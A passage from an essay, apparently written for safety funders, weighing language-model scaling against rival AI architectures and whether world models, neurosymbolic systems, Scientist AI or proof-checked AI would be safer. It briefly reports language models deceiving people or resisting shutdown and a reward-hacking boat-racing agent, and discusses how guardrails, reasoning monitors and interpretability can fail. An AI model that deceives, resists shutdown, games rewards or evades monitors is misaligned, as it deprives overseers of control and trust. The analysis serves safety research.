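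Azoulay and his colleagues started with 12,935 elite life scientists in the United States and identified 452 who had died while still active in research. They used software that finds related papers to map the small subfields each had worked in, and matched these with similar subfields whose stars were still alive. They compared how publication changed in the two groups after each death. A star's early death has little to do with the merits of rival ideas, so any difference between the groups likely resulted from the death.

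After a star scientist died, their former collaborators published about a fifth less in the subfield, while scientists who had never worked with the star published 8.6% more. These additional papers were disproportionately likely to become highly cited. Many of their authors came from outside the subfield and drew on different earlier work.

Few of the stars had held positions from which they could have blocked rivals directly, such as journal editorships or seats on grant panels. Outsiders seem to have stayed away because they did not want to challenge a dominant figure in that person's own subfield. But newcomers were slower to enter when the star's surviving collaborators held such positions, or when the people in the subfield were closely connected.

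This is the best evidence here that dominant researchers can discourage useful work without meaning to, and that good outsiders may be waiting for an opening. It is weaker evidence for funding dissenters. Citations measure influence, and the newcomers may have brought new methods without rejecting anything the star believed. The 8.6% rise is modest, and it came from life scientists, who could often enter a new subfield with the skills and equipment they already had. A funder who wants the same effect without waiting for a leading scientist to die could try inviting applications from people who have never worked with a field's leaders, and choosing reviewers who haven't either.

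## The record of scaling and its rivals up to late 2026

LeCun kept working on neural networks when most of his field preferred other methods, and now he is a dissenter again. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reported from a conference in July that he still regards language models as a dead end. Silver and advocates of neurosymbolic AI also want to go beyond language models, but they disagree with LeCun and with each other about how. Several of these people made predictions with dates, so a funder can compare their record with that of scaling.

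### Scaling

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the lists through many layers. In each layer, a step called attention updates each token's list with information from the most relevant earlier tokens. The model then gives each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, picks one, adds it to the text and starts again. Training adjusts the model's parameters to raise the probability of the token that came next in text written by people.

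Developers then add reinforcement learning. At first, people rated the model's answers, and it learned to produce the kind they liked. Increasingly, developers give the model tasks that a computer can check, such as writing a program that must pass certain tests, and reward the model when it succeeds.

The hard core of scaling, in Lakatos's sense, is the claim that general learning methods keep improving with more data and computing power, so designers need not build in human ideas about how to think. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, made this argument in his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson". Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* recounts the pattern Sutton saw from the 1950s on, in which researchers repeatedly taught computers what people knew about a subject and then lost to systems with more data and computation.

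In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI put numbers on the idea. They measured a model's loss, which is low when the model gives a high probability to the tokens that really come next. It fell smoothly as computing power, C, increased:

loss ∝ C^(−0.05)

Ten times the computing power multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89. Developers can use this relationship to predict a model's loss before they train it. Predicting which tasks the model will be able to do is much harder, and most people who tried have underestimated what models could do.

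METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures progress by models' time horizons. A model's time horizon is the time skilled people need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. Horizons on METR's tasks, which are mostly about software, were doubling about every 3.6 months.

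The trend is more reliable than the individual figures. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated the analysis while allowing for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) compared 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that a 30-minute task is hardly more difficult for them than a two-minute one. Above 30 minutes, longer tasks are harder, so the rise from one hour to 27 hours is more impressive than the earlier growth.

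AI has progressed faster in mathematics than almost everyone expected. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers answered a survey about when AI would solve an open problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions that each carry a $1 million prize. Their median answer was about 2054, according to Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems, a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. About 10,000 AI agents found the computer-checked proof in 88 hours, according to Live Science's "Why would you ruin your career?" (September 2026). By October, Todd writes, AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

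Todd's forecasts were higher than most but still too low. In August 2025 he expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September. He found that company leaders had been slightly too optimistic, while experts, the public and superforecasters (people with excellent records of predicting world events) had all underestimated progress.

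Forecasts for a single year did better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports a median forecast of 40% on FrontierMath for the end of 2025, and the result was 40.7%. On a cybersecurity test, however, the median was 20 percentage points too low. In January, Cotra predicted that the longest time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. In March, when a new model reached about 12 hours, she called this forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). That correction may have been premature, since November's 27 hours is close to her original forecast, although it comes from different tasks.

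### World models

LeCun's main objection to language models concerns what they predict. A language model can give every possible next token a probability because its vocabulary is finite, but nobody knows how to do this for every possible next frame of a video. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), LeCun argues that a system should ignore the details it cannot predict, as scientists do when they use the gas laws to relate pressure to temperature without tracking individual molecules.

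His alternative is the joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. It learns in four steps:

1. A neural network called an encoder turns what the system observes, x, into a representation, a list of numbers that keeps the gist and drops unpredictable detail.
2. An encoder does the same for what happens next, y.
3. A second network, the predictor, takes the first representation and any action, a, and tries to predict the second representation.
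4. Training adjusts the networks to shrink the error.

If E is the encoder and P the predictor, the error is

‖P(E(x), a) − E(y)‖²

The system can reach zero error without learning anything by giving every input the same representation. LeCun calls this collapse, and designers prevent it by also making the representation hold as much information about the input as possible.

A system with a good world model can plan by predicting the results of different sequences of actions and choosing the one whose result comes closest to its goal. LeCun thinks this would let it handle situations it had never met in training. The hard core of his programme is that intelligent systems must predict and plan using abstract representations instead of words or pixels.

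LeCun was right early on about self-supervised learning, in which a system learns by predicting some parts of its data from others. He had argued for it for years, and all language models now learn this way. But he was working on video and did not expect the main success to come from text. He says learning from video has turned out to be much harder.

JEPA has produced promising research but no important product. Transformer describes a robot using Meta's V-JEPA 2 that moved objects it had not seen before on command. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) reports that preprints from LeCun's circle in late May supported the theory behind JEPA's training target but found that current models remain brittle.

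The best-known world models from other companies generate pixels, which LeCun considers a mistake. Google's Genie 3 turns a written description into a scene that an AI agent can explore for a few minutes, though it can do little besides walk and jump. Oliver Cameron, who runs the world-model start-up Odyssey, told Transformer that today's general-purpose systems are roughly at the level of GPT-2, OpenAI's language model from 2019. They need far more data to improve, and some start-ups pay people to film themselves cooking and doing laundry. This approach applies scaling to video, and if it works, it will vindicate world models in general but count against LeCun's version.

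Language models may also learn world models without anyone designing them to. In 2022 researchers trained a small one on only lists of moves from the board game Othello. They found that it had formed an internal representation of the board and used it to choose moves. But when other researchers trained transformers to give nearly perfect driving directions in New York, the map the models learned contained impossible routes.

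### Do errors compound?

LeCun's most precise argument against language models is about long answers. He set it out in lecture slides in 2023. Suppose each token has a probability *e* of taking the answer off course, errors are independent and the model can never recover. The chance that an answer of *n* tokens is correct is then

(1 − e)^n

If *e* is 0.001, the chance of a correct answer is 90% at 100 tokens, 37% at 1,000 tokens and about one in 22,000 at 10,000 tokens. LeCun concluded that nobody could fix this without a major redesign. d'Avila Garcez (2025), in *Neurosymbolic AI*, makes a similar argument and proposes symbolic rules as the remedy, because a chain of exact rules stays exact at any length.

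The formula is correct, but the record since 2023 contradicts its assumptions. A model that completes a day's programming writes far more than 10,000 tokens. It makes mistakes, but it can run its program, read the error message and try again. If a model with an error rate of 0.001 catches and repairs 99% of its errors, the effective rate falls to 0.00001, and a 10,000-token answer succeeds 90% of the time. Models still fail more often on longer tasks, as LeCun's formula implies, but developers have cut the error rate much faster than he expected.

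He could reply, as he says in the interview with Manyika, that systems which generate many candidate answers and select the best are "no longer pure LLMs". On this view, developers have made some of the changes he asked for. But they kept the transformer and its token-by-token output, the parts he most wanted to replace. His prediction also cannot be proved wrong if every improved language model stops counting as a language model.

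### Reinforcement learning from experience

Silver's agents have to work out which situations tend to lead to more reward. One standard method, temporal-difference learning, gives each state s a value V(s), the total reward the agent expects from there on. After each step the agent makes a correction:

V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

Here r is the reward the agent just received, s′ is the new state, α sets the size of the correction and γ sets the weight of later rewards. Suppose the agent values a chess position at 0.5, makes a move, gets no reward and reaches a position it values at 0.9. If α is 0.1 and γ is 1, it raises the first position's value to 0.54. Over many games, the effect of winning passes backwards from the last moves to the first. Sutton and Andrew Barto described the method in the 1980s, and researchers later found that the brain's dopamine system appears to use it too.

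Silver's AlphaZero learned chess in 2017 by playing against itself, without studying human games, and beat the leading chess program, Stockfish. The hard core of his programme is that a system can reach superhuman intelligence through its own experience, without imitating people. In their April 2025 essay "Welcome to the Era of Experience", Silver and Sutton predicted that learning from experience would become the main source of progress and that the data it generated would eventually dwarf human data.

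The first part of that prediction has held up well, since much of language models' recent progress has come from reinforcement learning. But these models still get most of their knowledge from human text, so their success does not test Silver's more radical claim that a system can do without such text.

AlphaZero is limited evidence for that claim because a chess program is given the rules, gets a clear result and can play millions of games quickly, while feedback in a company or a biology laboratory is slow and ambiguous. Silver's new company, Ineffable Intelligence, has no product yet and probably won't have one for some time.

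### Neurosymbolic AI

Neurosymbolic systems come in several forms. Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry pairs a language model with a symbolic engine, which applies the rules of geometry to deduce everything it can from a diagram. If that does not prove the theorem, the language model adds something to the diagram, such as a new point, and the engine runs again. Other researchers build rules into training by penalising a network when its answers break them.

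d’Avila Garcez wants to go back and forth between the two kinds of system. A network learns from data, researchers extract rules from it, check and reason with them, and then put them back into a smaller network. For example, a network might learn from pictures which towers of blocks are taller than others. If researchers can extract the rule that X exceeds Z whenever X exceeds Y and Y exceeds Z, they can apply it to towers of any height, or to numbers. He admits that extraction is the bottleneck, and that it may be impossible for networks as large as today's language models.

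The hard core of this position is that reliable reasoning needs explicit symbols, which networks will not acquire just by training on more examples. Belle and Marcus argue that networks fail on inputs unlike their training data, cannot be guaranteed to obey constraints, and have difficulty distinguishing causes from correlations. They consider symbols necessary for progress but not sufficient.

Marcus has made the boldest predictions. In 2022 he published the essay "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall". In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few people to predict the coming progress in mathematics, and Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy". The Navier–Stokes proof appeared 14 months later. Belle and Marcus also cited 2025 studies by Apple and Salesforce as evidence that language models were probably unreliable for complex reasoning. Models still make elementary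 mistakes, but the idea that they were near their limits was wrong.

Systems that their developers call neurosymbolic have achieved less since AlphaGeometry. Unreasonable Labs asked its system for a 3D-printed sheet that was strong, flexible and light, and reports that the system produced a successful design based on a butterfly's wing. Journalists at Transformer gave the same problem to Claude Opus 4.8, an ordinary commercial language model, and got a similar design that looked passable to them. Scientists had published on such structures for decades, so neither system needed to invent the idea.

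Critics of neurosymbolic AI include other dissenters. LeCun has called it "incompatible" with the way neural networks learn, and Sutton told a journalist that adding hand-crafted symbols is "probably a mistake".

### Who gets the credit for a checked proof?

When a language model writes a proof and a symbolic program checks it, both sides can claim the success. Belle and Marcus count AlphaGeometry, AlphaProof, and language models that use a code interpreter to run the programs they write as neurosymbolic. AlphaProof is a DeepMind system that searches for proofs in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check. Silver and Sutton instead used it as an example of learning from experience. Marcus argued in 2025 that the mainstream models o3 and Grok 4 had "accidentally vindicated" his approach.

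The advocates are less certain in their footnotes. Belle and Marcus leave open whether adding a Python interpreter counts in the same way as adding a program that solves logical formulas. d'Avila Garcez says that a language model is not neurosymbolic just because it reads and writes symbols or because programmers wrote it in Python. In his view, an AI agent becomes neurosymbolic when it writes code and something executes it.

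The choice of definition changes the score:

| What counts as neurosymbolic | Language model with a proof checker | Language model that runs code | Record by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any network that uses a symbolic tool | Yes | Yes | A great success, with all the leading AI companies investing in it |
| A network and a symbolic reasoner that search for the answer together | Only if the checker guides the search | Only if the code does the reasoning | Some successes, such as AlphaGeometry |
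| A network with rules built into it or extracted from it | No | No | Small demonstrations and little private money |

A grant applicant cannot consistently claim both the successes in the first row and the lack of funding in the last. If the mathematical proofs of 2026 are neurosymbolic achievements, the approach is thriving and does not need a charity's help, so an applicant who argues that it is neglected cannot also cite the proofs as evidence for it.

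A funder could instead ask which part of the system improved. Lean has existed since 2013 and Python since 1991, and mathematicians could use both for years without solving a Millennium problem. The models changed enormously just before one was solved, which suggests that better models caused the recent progress. The checkers still matter, because they also provide the rewards that models learn from in training.

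An experiment could measure separately how much a new model and a symbolic checker each improve results. In a hypothetical case, an old model solves five problems alone and ten with the checker, while a new model solves 40 alone and 80 with it. The new model multiplies the score by eight, and the checker doubles it. Researchers could then train another model without rewards from a checker to find out how much of the eightfold gain depended on symbolic tools.

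Supporters of scaling can also change what counts as scaling. Here the term includes training on tasks, so scaling gets credit for reinforcement learning. If the term covered only bigger networks and more text, scaling would have to share that credit. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, calls 2020 to 2025 the age of scaling and thinks the field has now returned to an age of research, "just with big computers".

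### Where language models are still weak

The dissenters' case is strongest for work that a computer cannot easily check. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning is difficult to apply when success is hard to define or takes years to confirm, as when a researcher chooses a new direction.

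In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) finds a similar gap in data from inside AI companies. At an 80% success rate, the task lengths he extrapolates from benchmarks are 33 times those OpenAI measured in its own work and 41 times those Google measured. He also finds that the gap is growing. However, METR reports that models are improving on hard-to-score tasks too, and no rival architecture has been shown to do this kind of work better.

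Current AI also learns slowly. A writer for the publication Transformer got a Florida driving licence after 50 hours of supervised practice, whereas Waymo's self-driving system has covered more than 200 million miles on real roads and billions in simulation. The comparison is a little unfair, since a teenager has already spent years learning how objects and people move. It is also poor evidence for scaling's rivals, because Waymo's system is not a language model and already learns from experience.

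Jiayuan Mao's research provides more direct evidence for neurosymbolic AI. Her system uses a neural network to recognise objects in a scene and a symbolic program to answer questions about them, such as whether a rubber ball is behind a green cube. She told Scientific American that a pure neural network needs 700,000 examples to reach 99% accuracy, while her system reaches the same accuracy with a tenth as many and 92% with a hundredth. The scenes are simple, and a fair test would repeat the comparison with the best current models on tasks that neither side had designed for.

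*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, which LeCun co-wrote, proposes judging AI systems by how quickly they learn new tasks. This would be a good test of the rivals to scaling, because their proponents claim they learn new tasks faster. A funder could pay for the test without choosing which approach to back.

Many researchers share the dissenters' doubts. In 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence asked its members whether neural networks alone could match or surpass human intelligence. The "vast majority" said no, according to Scientific American, and most thought AI would need to rely heavily on symbolic methods. But the survey came before the proofs of 2026, and AI researchers' forecasts about mathematics had been wrong by decades.

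Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, gives the dissenters stronger support because his company has invested so heavily in scaling. In a 2026 interview he said that existing techniques might reach AGI with some innovation, but he saw a roughly 50% chance that one or two big ideas are still missing. OpenAI has hired Noam Shazeer, one of the transformer's inventors, to study new architectures.

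The chance that a rival will win is smaller than the even chance that ideas are missing, because developers might add the missing ideas to language models. Suppose there is a 30% chance that any missing ideas arrive as a different architecture. The rivals' total chance is then 15%. In the earlier example of a safety funder with 100 units to spend, a single rival with that chance would get about 24 units. If three unrelated rivals had a 5% chance each, the best split would give each of them less than 4 units, or 11 in total. A funder who treats the rivals as a single bet will therefore overestimate how much to spend on them.

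### The money behind the rivals

The table gives the latest known funding round of each of the main rivals.

| Company | Approach | Funding |
|---|---|---|
| AMI Labs | World models based on JEPA | $1.03 billion |
| World Labs | World models that generate 3D scenes | $1 billion, at a reported value of $5 billion |
| Ineffable Intelligence | Reinforcement learning from experience | Over $1 billion |
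| Odyssey | World models that generate interactive video | $310 million, at a value of $1.45 billion |
| Unreasonable Labs | Neurosymbolic AI for scientific research | $13.5 million |

On 28 September 2026, World Labs (2026) announced an agreement to join the chip maker AMD. The deal, which would end World Labs' independence, should close by the end of the year if regulators approve. World Labs' founder, Fei-Fei Li, will become AMD's chief scientist. The company gave getting "closer to the hardware" as one of its reasons, which makes sense if the available chips help decide which ideas succeed. The investment arms of Nvidia and AMD also back Odyssey, alongside Amazon, according to the Irish Times' *Amazon backs AI start-up developing models to simulate physical world* (2026).

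AMI Labs is still in a "research and building phase" and does not discuss its product plans, according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), which summarises a TechCrunch report from September. LeCun believes strongly in publishing research because scientists who keep their results to themselves can fool themselves. Outsiders can judge his approach only if AMI Labs publishes its failures as well as its successes.

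The five rounds total about $3.4 billion. Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, raised about $81 billion when it went public in November, according to the Associated Press's "Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever". The rivals have far less money than the leading language-model companies. The large companies also work on alternatives. Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft have world-model projects, and IBM backs neurosymbolic methods.

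Unreasonable Labs, which combines symbols with an existing language model, received only 0.4% of that $3.4 billion. Methods that build rules into networks or extract them, as d'Avila Garcez proposes, have even less visible private support, and he says that the industry's leaders have not adopted them. A grant would make the most difference to these methods. It could also pay for public tests that compare the approaches, since a company has little reason to fund a test that its own approach might lose.

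## Whether a different architecture would be safer

Supporters of several rival architectures say theirs would be safer by design, which could justify funding one even if it performed no better than a language model. LeCun wants to build limits into how a system plans, and neurosymbolic researchers want rules that people can read. Yoshua Bengio, who worked on neural networks alongside Hinton and LeCun, wants a predictor that has no goals. A British government programme set out to require mathematical proof of safety before an AI system acts. Nobody has yet shown any of these advantages in a system as capable as the leading language models.

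### Limits inside the planner

In his 2022 paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, LeCun gave his planner a cost module, which scores the outcomes that the world model predicts. Designers fix part of the module so that training cannot change it. LeCun has since proposed adding guardrails, which are costs for outcomes such as injuring someone. The planner then looks for the actions with the lowest total:

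total cost = task cost + guardrail cost

Suppose a delivery robot can drive through a crowd in 20 seconds or around it in 45. If each second adds 1 penalty point and a predicted collision adds 1,000, the robot goes around. A language model's developer trains it to avoid harmful actions and hopes the training works in new situations. LeCun's planner would apply a penalty like this to every plan it considers, including plans for situations its designers never imagined.

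The limit fails if the world model makes a bad prediction or the designers leave out a penalty. If the model doesn't predict that a child will step out, the predicted collision penalty is zero. If the designers penalise collisions but not near misses, the robot may pass a centimetre from people's feet. Byrnes's example of the fitness tracker on a paint shaker shows the same weakness in agents that pursue rewards. Better planning can make this weakness worse, because a planner that searches more options is more likely to find one whose harm nobody thought to penalise.

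People would also find the system's reasoning harder to follow, because the system would not plan in words. Language models often write out their reasoning, which people and monitoring software can read, although the words may not reflect how the model reached its answer. LeCun's planner would produce lists of numbers instead. Engineers could train another network to turn those numbers into pictures, but JEPA is designed to discard unpredictable detail, and an inspector might need some of that detail.

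LeCun is not very worried about such problems. According to Fortune (2026), he does not think today's AI systems pose catastrophic risks. French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled* reports that he compared blocking language models over safety fears to resisting the printing press. Safety research on his design may therefore depend on outsiders.

### Rules that people can read

Symbolic AI was easy to inspect. Transformer recounts that researchers in the 1970s asked doctors how they recognised bacterial infections and turned the answers into hundreds of if-then rules. People could see how the program reached a diagnosis, but it lacked any knowledge that the doctors could not put into words.

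Neurosymbolic systems use a neural network to fill that gap, and the network is hard to inspect. Suppose a hospital's system has a rule against giving penicillin to patients who are allergic to it. Software can prove that no combination of the system's other rules overrides this one. But if the network misreads a scanned note and misses the allergy, the system can follow every rule and still prescribe penicillin. The safety benefit therefore depends on how much of the task the symbolic rules handle, and in the most successful neurosymbolic systems, a language model handles most of it.

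### A predictor without goals

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) traces the danger of language models to their training. A model that imitates people may pick up human drives such as self-preservation, and one rewarded for pleasing people may learn to manipulate them. The paper's alternative, Scientist AI, estimates how likely statements are to be true. LawZero, a non-profit that Bengio founded in Montreal, is developing it.

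The design has four steps:

1. Software labels the training data, separating facts, such as measurements and proofs, from things people have said. "The Earth is flat" becomes "this person wrote that the Earth is flat".
2. The system looks for explanations of what people said. It must consider that a claim is true, but a shared false belief may explain the evidence better.
3. Training adjusts a network called the Predictor to fit a fixed set of data. Developers never reward it for what happens after people use its answers, or choose between versions on that basis.
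4. Before the system releases an answer or takes an action, a guardrail asks the Predictor how much this would raise the risk of a specified harm. If the increase is too large, the guardrail blocks it.

In an example from *AI Safety* (2026), an AI agent proposes installing a software patch, and the Predictor first estimates the likely benefits and harms. Independent checks would supplement this estimate.

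The guardrail measures the increase in risk in log-odds. If p₁ is the probability of harm after releasing an answer and p₀ the probability after withholding it, the guardrail blocks the answer when

ln(p₁/(1 − p₁)) − ln(p₀/(1 − p₀)) ≥ α

Designers choose the threshold α. At 0.5, the guardrail blocks an answer that raises the risk of harm from 0.1% to 0.2%, because the log-odds rise by 0.69. It allows an answer that raises the risk from 10% to 11%, which adds ten times as much risk, because the log-odds rise by only 0.11. Designers would need a lower threshold where harm is already likely.

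Bengio and colleagues also argue that training is very unlikely to produce a dangerous Predictor by accident. They group possible Predictors by how well they meet the training objective and prove that

chance of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group before training, and C is the most that training can multiply a group's share. If R is one in a trillion and C is 1,000, the chance of getting a dangerous Predictor is at most one in a billion. The proof is short, but showing that R and C are small is hard, and nobody can compute either in practice.

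The argument for a small R is that serious harm usually requires many errors in the same direction. Bengio and colleagues imagine a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot that would have to wrongly approve 100 messages to each of 100 users to cause serious harm. If each error had a 1% chance and the errors were independent, the chance of all 10,000 would be 10^(−20,000). They say this is only an illustration and their theorem does not assume independence. But errors can share a cause. If 1% of Predictors could not recognise emotional dependence and made all 10,000 errors for that reason, R would be at least 1%.

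Researchers can test the claim by training many Predictors and searching for dangerous ones among those with similar scores. Finding many dangerous ones would refute the claim, but it could still be false if they found none.

The argument covers only goals that arise inside the Predictor, and excludes deliberate misuse, isolated honest mistakes and the safety of agents that developers build on top. Designers also have to define the harm that the guardrail is meant to detect. Bengio and colleagues concede that a definition robust to optimisation would "arguably already solve the alignment problem", but say that theirs need not be perfect because only the guardrail and the safety analysis use it. This reply is weaker when the guardrail screens an ordinary AI agent, because an agent pursuing a goal may find harms the definition leaves out.

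Bengio told Fortune in January that he was "very confident" that people can build AI without hidden goals. So far he has a theory but no working system. None of the three papers featured on LawZero's research page reports results from a trained Scientist AI. The organisation had about 40 staff in July, according to *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* (Patriquin, 2026), and wants to start with a guardrail for other companies' models. In September, LawZero (2026) announced that Canada and Germany had committed up to C$300 million. The money will help pay for a Berlin office and a computing partnership in Canada, according to *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (Soltys, 2026).

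In April Bengio described two planned experiments to the podcast host Rob Wiblin. LawZero will train small models from scratch and compare them with ordinary models of the same size trained on the same data. It will also retrain existing models to behave more like Scientist AI, which is quicker but loses the mathematical guarantees. A full-scale version would cost billions of dollars, and critics fear it would come too late.

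Scientist AI counts as a different architecture because it changes what the network learns to predict and how the system reasons. It can keep the transformer and most of the usual training data, which makes it easier for a large company to adopt than LeCun's design. But it gives up the kind of reinforcement learning that rewards a system for reaching goals in the world, so it may be worse at practical tasks. Bengio expects it to be better at them, because a system that understands causes should cope better with new situations. LawZero's comparison of small models could provide the first evidence about who is right.

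### Proof before action

Guaranteed safe AI relies less on the AI system behaving well. It has three parts. The world model is a mathematical description of the environment that people can inspect. The specification defines acceptable outcomes. The verifier checks a proof that the system's plan meets the specification. An untrusted AI system can do the hard work of finding the proof, because a small, trusted program can check it.

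Suppose a controller fills a water tank that overflows at 100 litres. Each minute a tenth of the water drains out and the controller adds at most 8 litres. If the tank holds x litres now, it will hold at most 0.9x + 8 litres a minute later. If x is 80 or less, so is 0.9x + 8, so a tank that starts below 80 litres will never overflow. This proof covers every possible sequence of the controller's actions, which testing could not do.

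But the proof applies only to the model. If the model leaves out rain that adds 5 litres a minute, a tank holding 80 litres can overflow in the fifth minute. A water tank is easy to describe accurately, but for an AI system that advises millions of people, someone would have to model how people respond and specify which responses are acceptable.

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) backed this approach with £59 million. Ammann recalls in *Safeguarded AI* the original hope that successful demonstrations would persuade the world to deploy powerful AI only behind a "gatekeeper" that checks such proofs. But in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said he had stopped choosing a team to develop specialised AI for the programme because he expected ordinary frontier models to acquire many of the necessary skills soon. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside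 for that work to tools for writing and checking proofs. By May 2026 Ammann, who had succeeded Dalrymple as director, considered timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely.

ARIA also cancelled a planned funding call for physical systems. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* lists its newest grants, which give £22 million to eight projects that will test whether AI can help prove that real software and hardware are secure. A US military programme offers a good precedent. It tested software with formally verified parts on real vehicles, including a helicopter, and those parts withstood sustained attacks by testers. But proving that a piece of code is secure is a much narrower task than proving that a general-purpose AI system is safe.

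Language models overtook ARIA's plans for specialised AI, and its programme now aims to check those models' work. The tools it is building do not depend on which architecture becomes dominant, so they are a safer investment for a funder than the original plan.

### What systems learn from human text

Marblestone argues that language models absorb roughly human values, and thinks the industry may have "dodged a bullet" by commercialising them first. This argument is a reason to doubt that most rival architectures would be safer. In an early OpenAI experiment that Transformer describes, agents trained by reinforcement learning to play a boat-racing game drove in circles collecting points instead of finishing the race. A system trained on human writing would at least have learned what people mean by a race.

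Bengio also thinks that models absorb human dispositions from text, but he considers this a danger. His team cites experiments in which language models deceived people or resisted shutdown. His view is compatible with Marblestone's, because Marblestone compares language models with agents that learn only from rewards, while Bengio compares them with a predictor that has no goals. A language model could be safer than Silver's agents and more dangerous than a working Scientist AI.

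Developers are also training language models with more reinforcement learning, which makes them more like the agents Marblestone fears. If that training weakens the values the models absorbed from text, their safety advantage will shrink. A funder could have researchers measure this by testing the same model before, during and after reinforcement learning.

### Which safety methods carry over

Researchers have developed most current safety methods on language models. How well each method would work on another architecture depends on which features of language models it relies on. The table lists the methods by how well they should carry over, from best to worst.

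| Method | What should still work | What might fail |
|---|---|---|
| Formal verification | Proofs about code or plans, whoever or whatever wrote them | Proofs about the inside of a large network, which are already very hard |
| Evaluations | Tests of what a system does in a realistic task | Tests that consist of written questions |
| Interpretability tools | General methods for finding patterns inside neural networks | Detailed findings about particular parts of a transformer |
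| Training from feedback | Ratings of behaviour, if the system can learn from them | Methods that rely on a model already understanding human language and values |
| Reading a model's reasoning | Little, unless the system also reasons in words | Monitoring of systems that plan in hidden states |

Scientist AI is an exception in two of these rows. Its explanations are in ordinary language, so people could still read them, although Bengio and colleagues accept that the network might contain beliefs it cannot put into words. Its designers also deliberately exclude training from human approval.

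One experiment has tested part of the interpretability row. *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (Paulo, Marshall and Belrose, 2024) applied three methods developed for transformers to Mamba and RWKV, language models that carry information forward in a compressed state instead of looking back at every earlier token. The methods steer a model's answers, read its developing prediction from its inner layers, and recover correct answers from a model that has learned to give false ones. Most of them worked, which is encouraging. But Mamba and RWKV still learn to predict text, so the result is weak evidence about a planner that has learned from video and doesn't use words internally.

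Many safety results have been tested only on transformers. LawZero found that language models from the Llama, Olmo and Qwen families could detect when researchers had tampered with their internal activity, often with perfect accuracy. All three families are transformers, so the result does not show that models with other architectures would do the same.

According to Ammann, one of the questions ARIA is still watching is how well alignment methods survive a change of paradigm. A funder could get a partial answer cheaply by adding a test to LawZero's planned comparison. Researchers could train an ordinary model and a small Scientist AI to underestimate the same kind of harm, then see whether inspectors using the same tools find the fault equally often in both. A similar test on a small world model would be more informative, because a world model has less in common with a language model than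 a Scientist AI does.

### Speeding up the wrong system

Funding a safer design can also make AI more capable. Bengio thinks that Scientist AI might outperform current models and that developers could turn its Predictor into an agent by asking which actions would achieve a goal safely. Someone else could ask the same question without requiring safety. Bengio acknowledges that people could remove the guardrail, and he now thinks the misuse of AI to concentrate power is probably more likely than an accidental loss of control.

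Even proof-checking tools could help make AI more capable in general. ARIA will release its tools for anyone to use, and Dalrymple expects AI companies to train models with them. He calls this a "win-win" because models that are better at proving things also make the tools more useful. But a company could use the models' improved reasoning for any purpose.

The usual reply is that somebody will build powerful AI anyway, so funders should try to make sure that the safer designs come first. Whether this justifies a grant depends on how easily others can copy the capability without the safety. Suppose the dominant design carries a 10% risk of catastrophe, the safer one 4%, and a copy of the safer one without its safeguards 20%. Let s be the amount by which a grant raises the chance that the safer design replaces the dominant one, and t the amount by which it raises the chance that the unsafe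 copy does. The grant reduces risk only if

s × (10% − 4%) > t × (20% − 10%)

It does harm once t is more than 60% of s. These numbers are invented, and the calculation ignores the harm of making powerful AI arrive sooner, when society has had less time to prepare. But it shows why a funder should prefer safety features that a copier cannot easily remove. LeCun's and Bengio's guardrails are both easy to remove because they are separate from the parts that make the system capable.

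Funders have strong reason to be cautious about paying to build a rival architecture. LeCun's and Silver's companies have little need for a small grant. LawZero has a better safety argument, but after its C$300 million commitment, a few million dollars would probably do more good if given to an independent group trying to refute LawZero's assumptions. A small neurosymbolic project would need to show that its symbolic rules control the parts of the system that could cause serious harm.

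Safety research on rival architectures that others are building carries less of this risk. Some remains, because a planner that reliably does what people want is also a better product. A funder could pay researchers to look for missing terms in the cost function of LeCun's kind of planner, or to translate its hidden plans into a form people can check. They could do both on small systems. The work would be most valuable before a company has a product to protect, while its designers can still change the architecture.

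Unpopular safety research on language models does not speed up the development of a rival architecture, but it can make the dominant systems more capable. If a rival overtakes them, how useful the research remains will depend on its method. Proof tools and realistic behavioural tests should keep most of their value. Many of ambitious interpretability's detailed findings about transformers would no longer apply, so a researcher who wants to present it as a hedge against a new architecture should test the same tools on at least one system that does not learn from text.

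## Where AI safety money and effort go now

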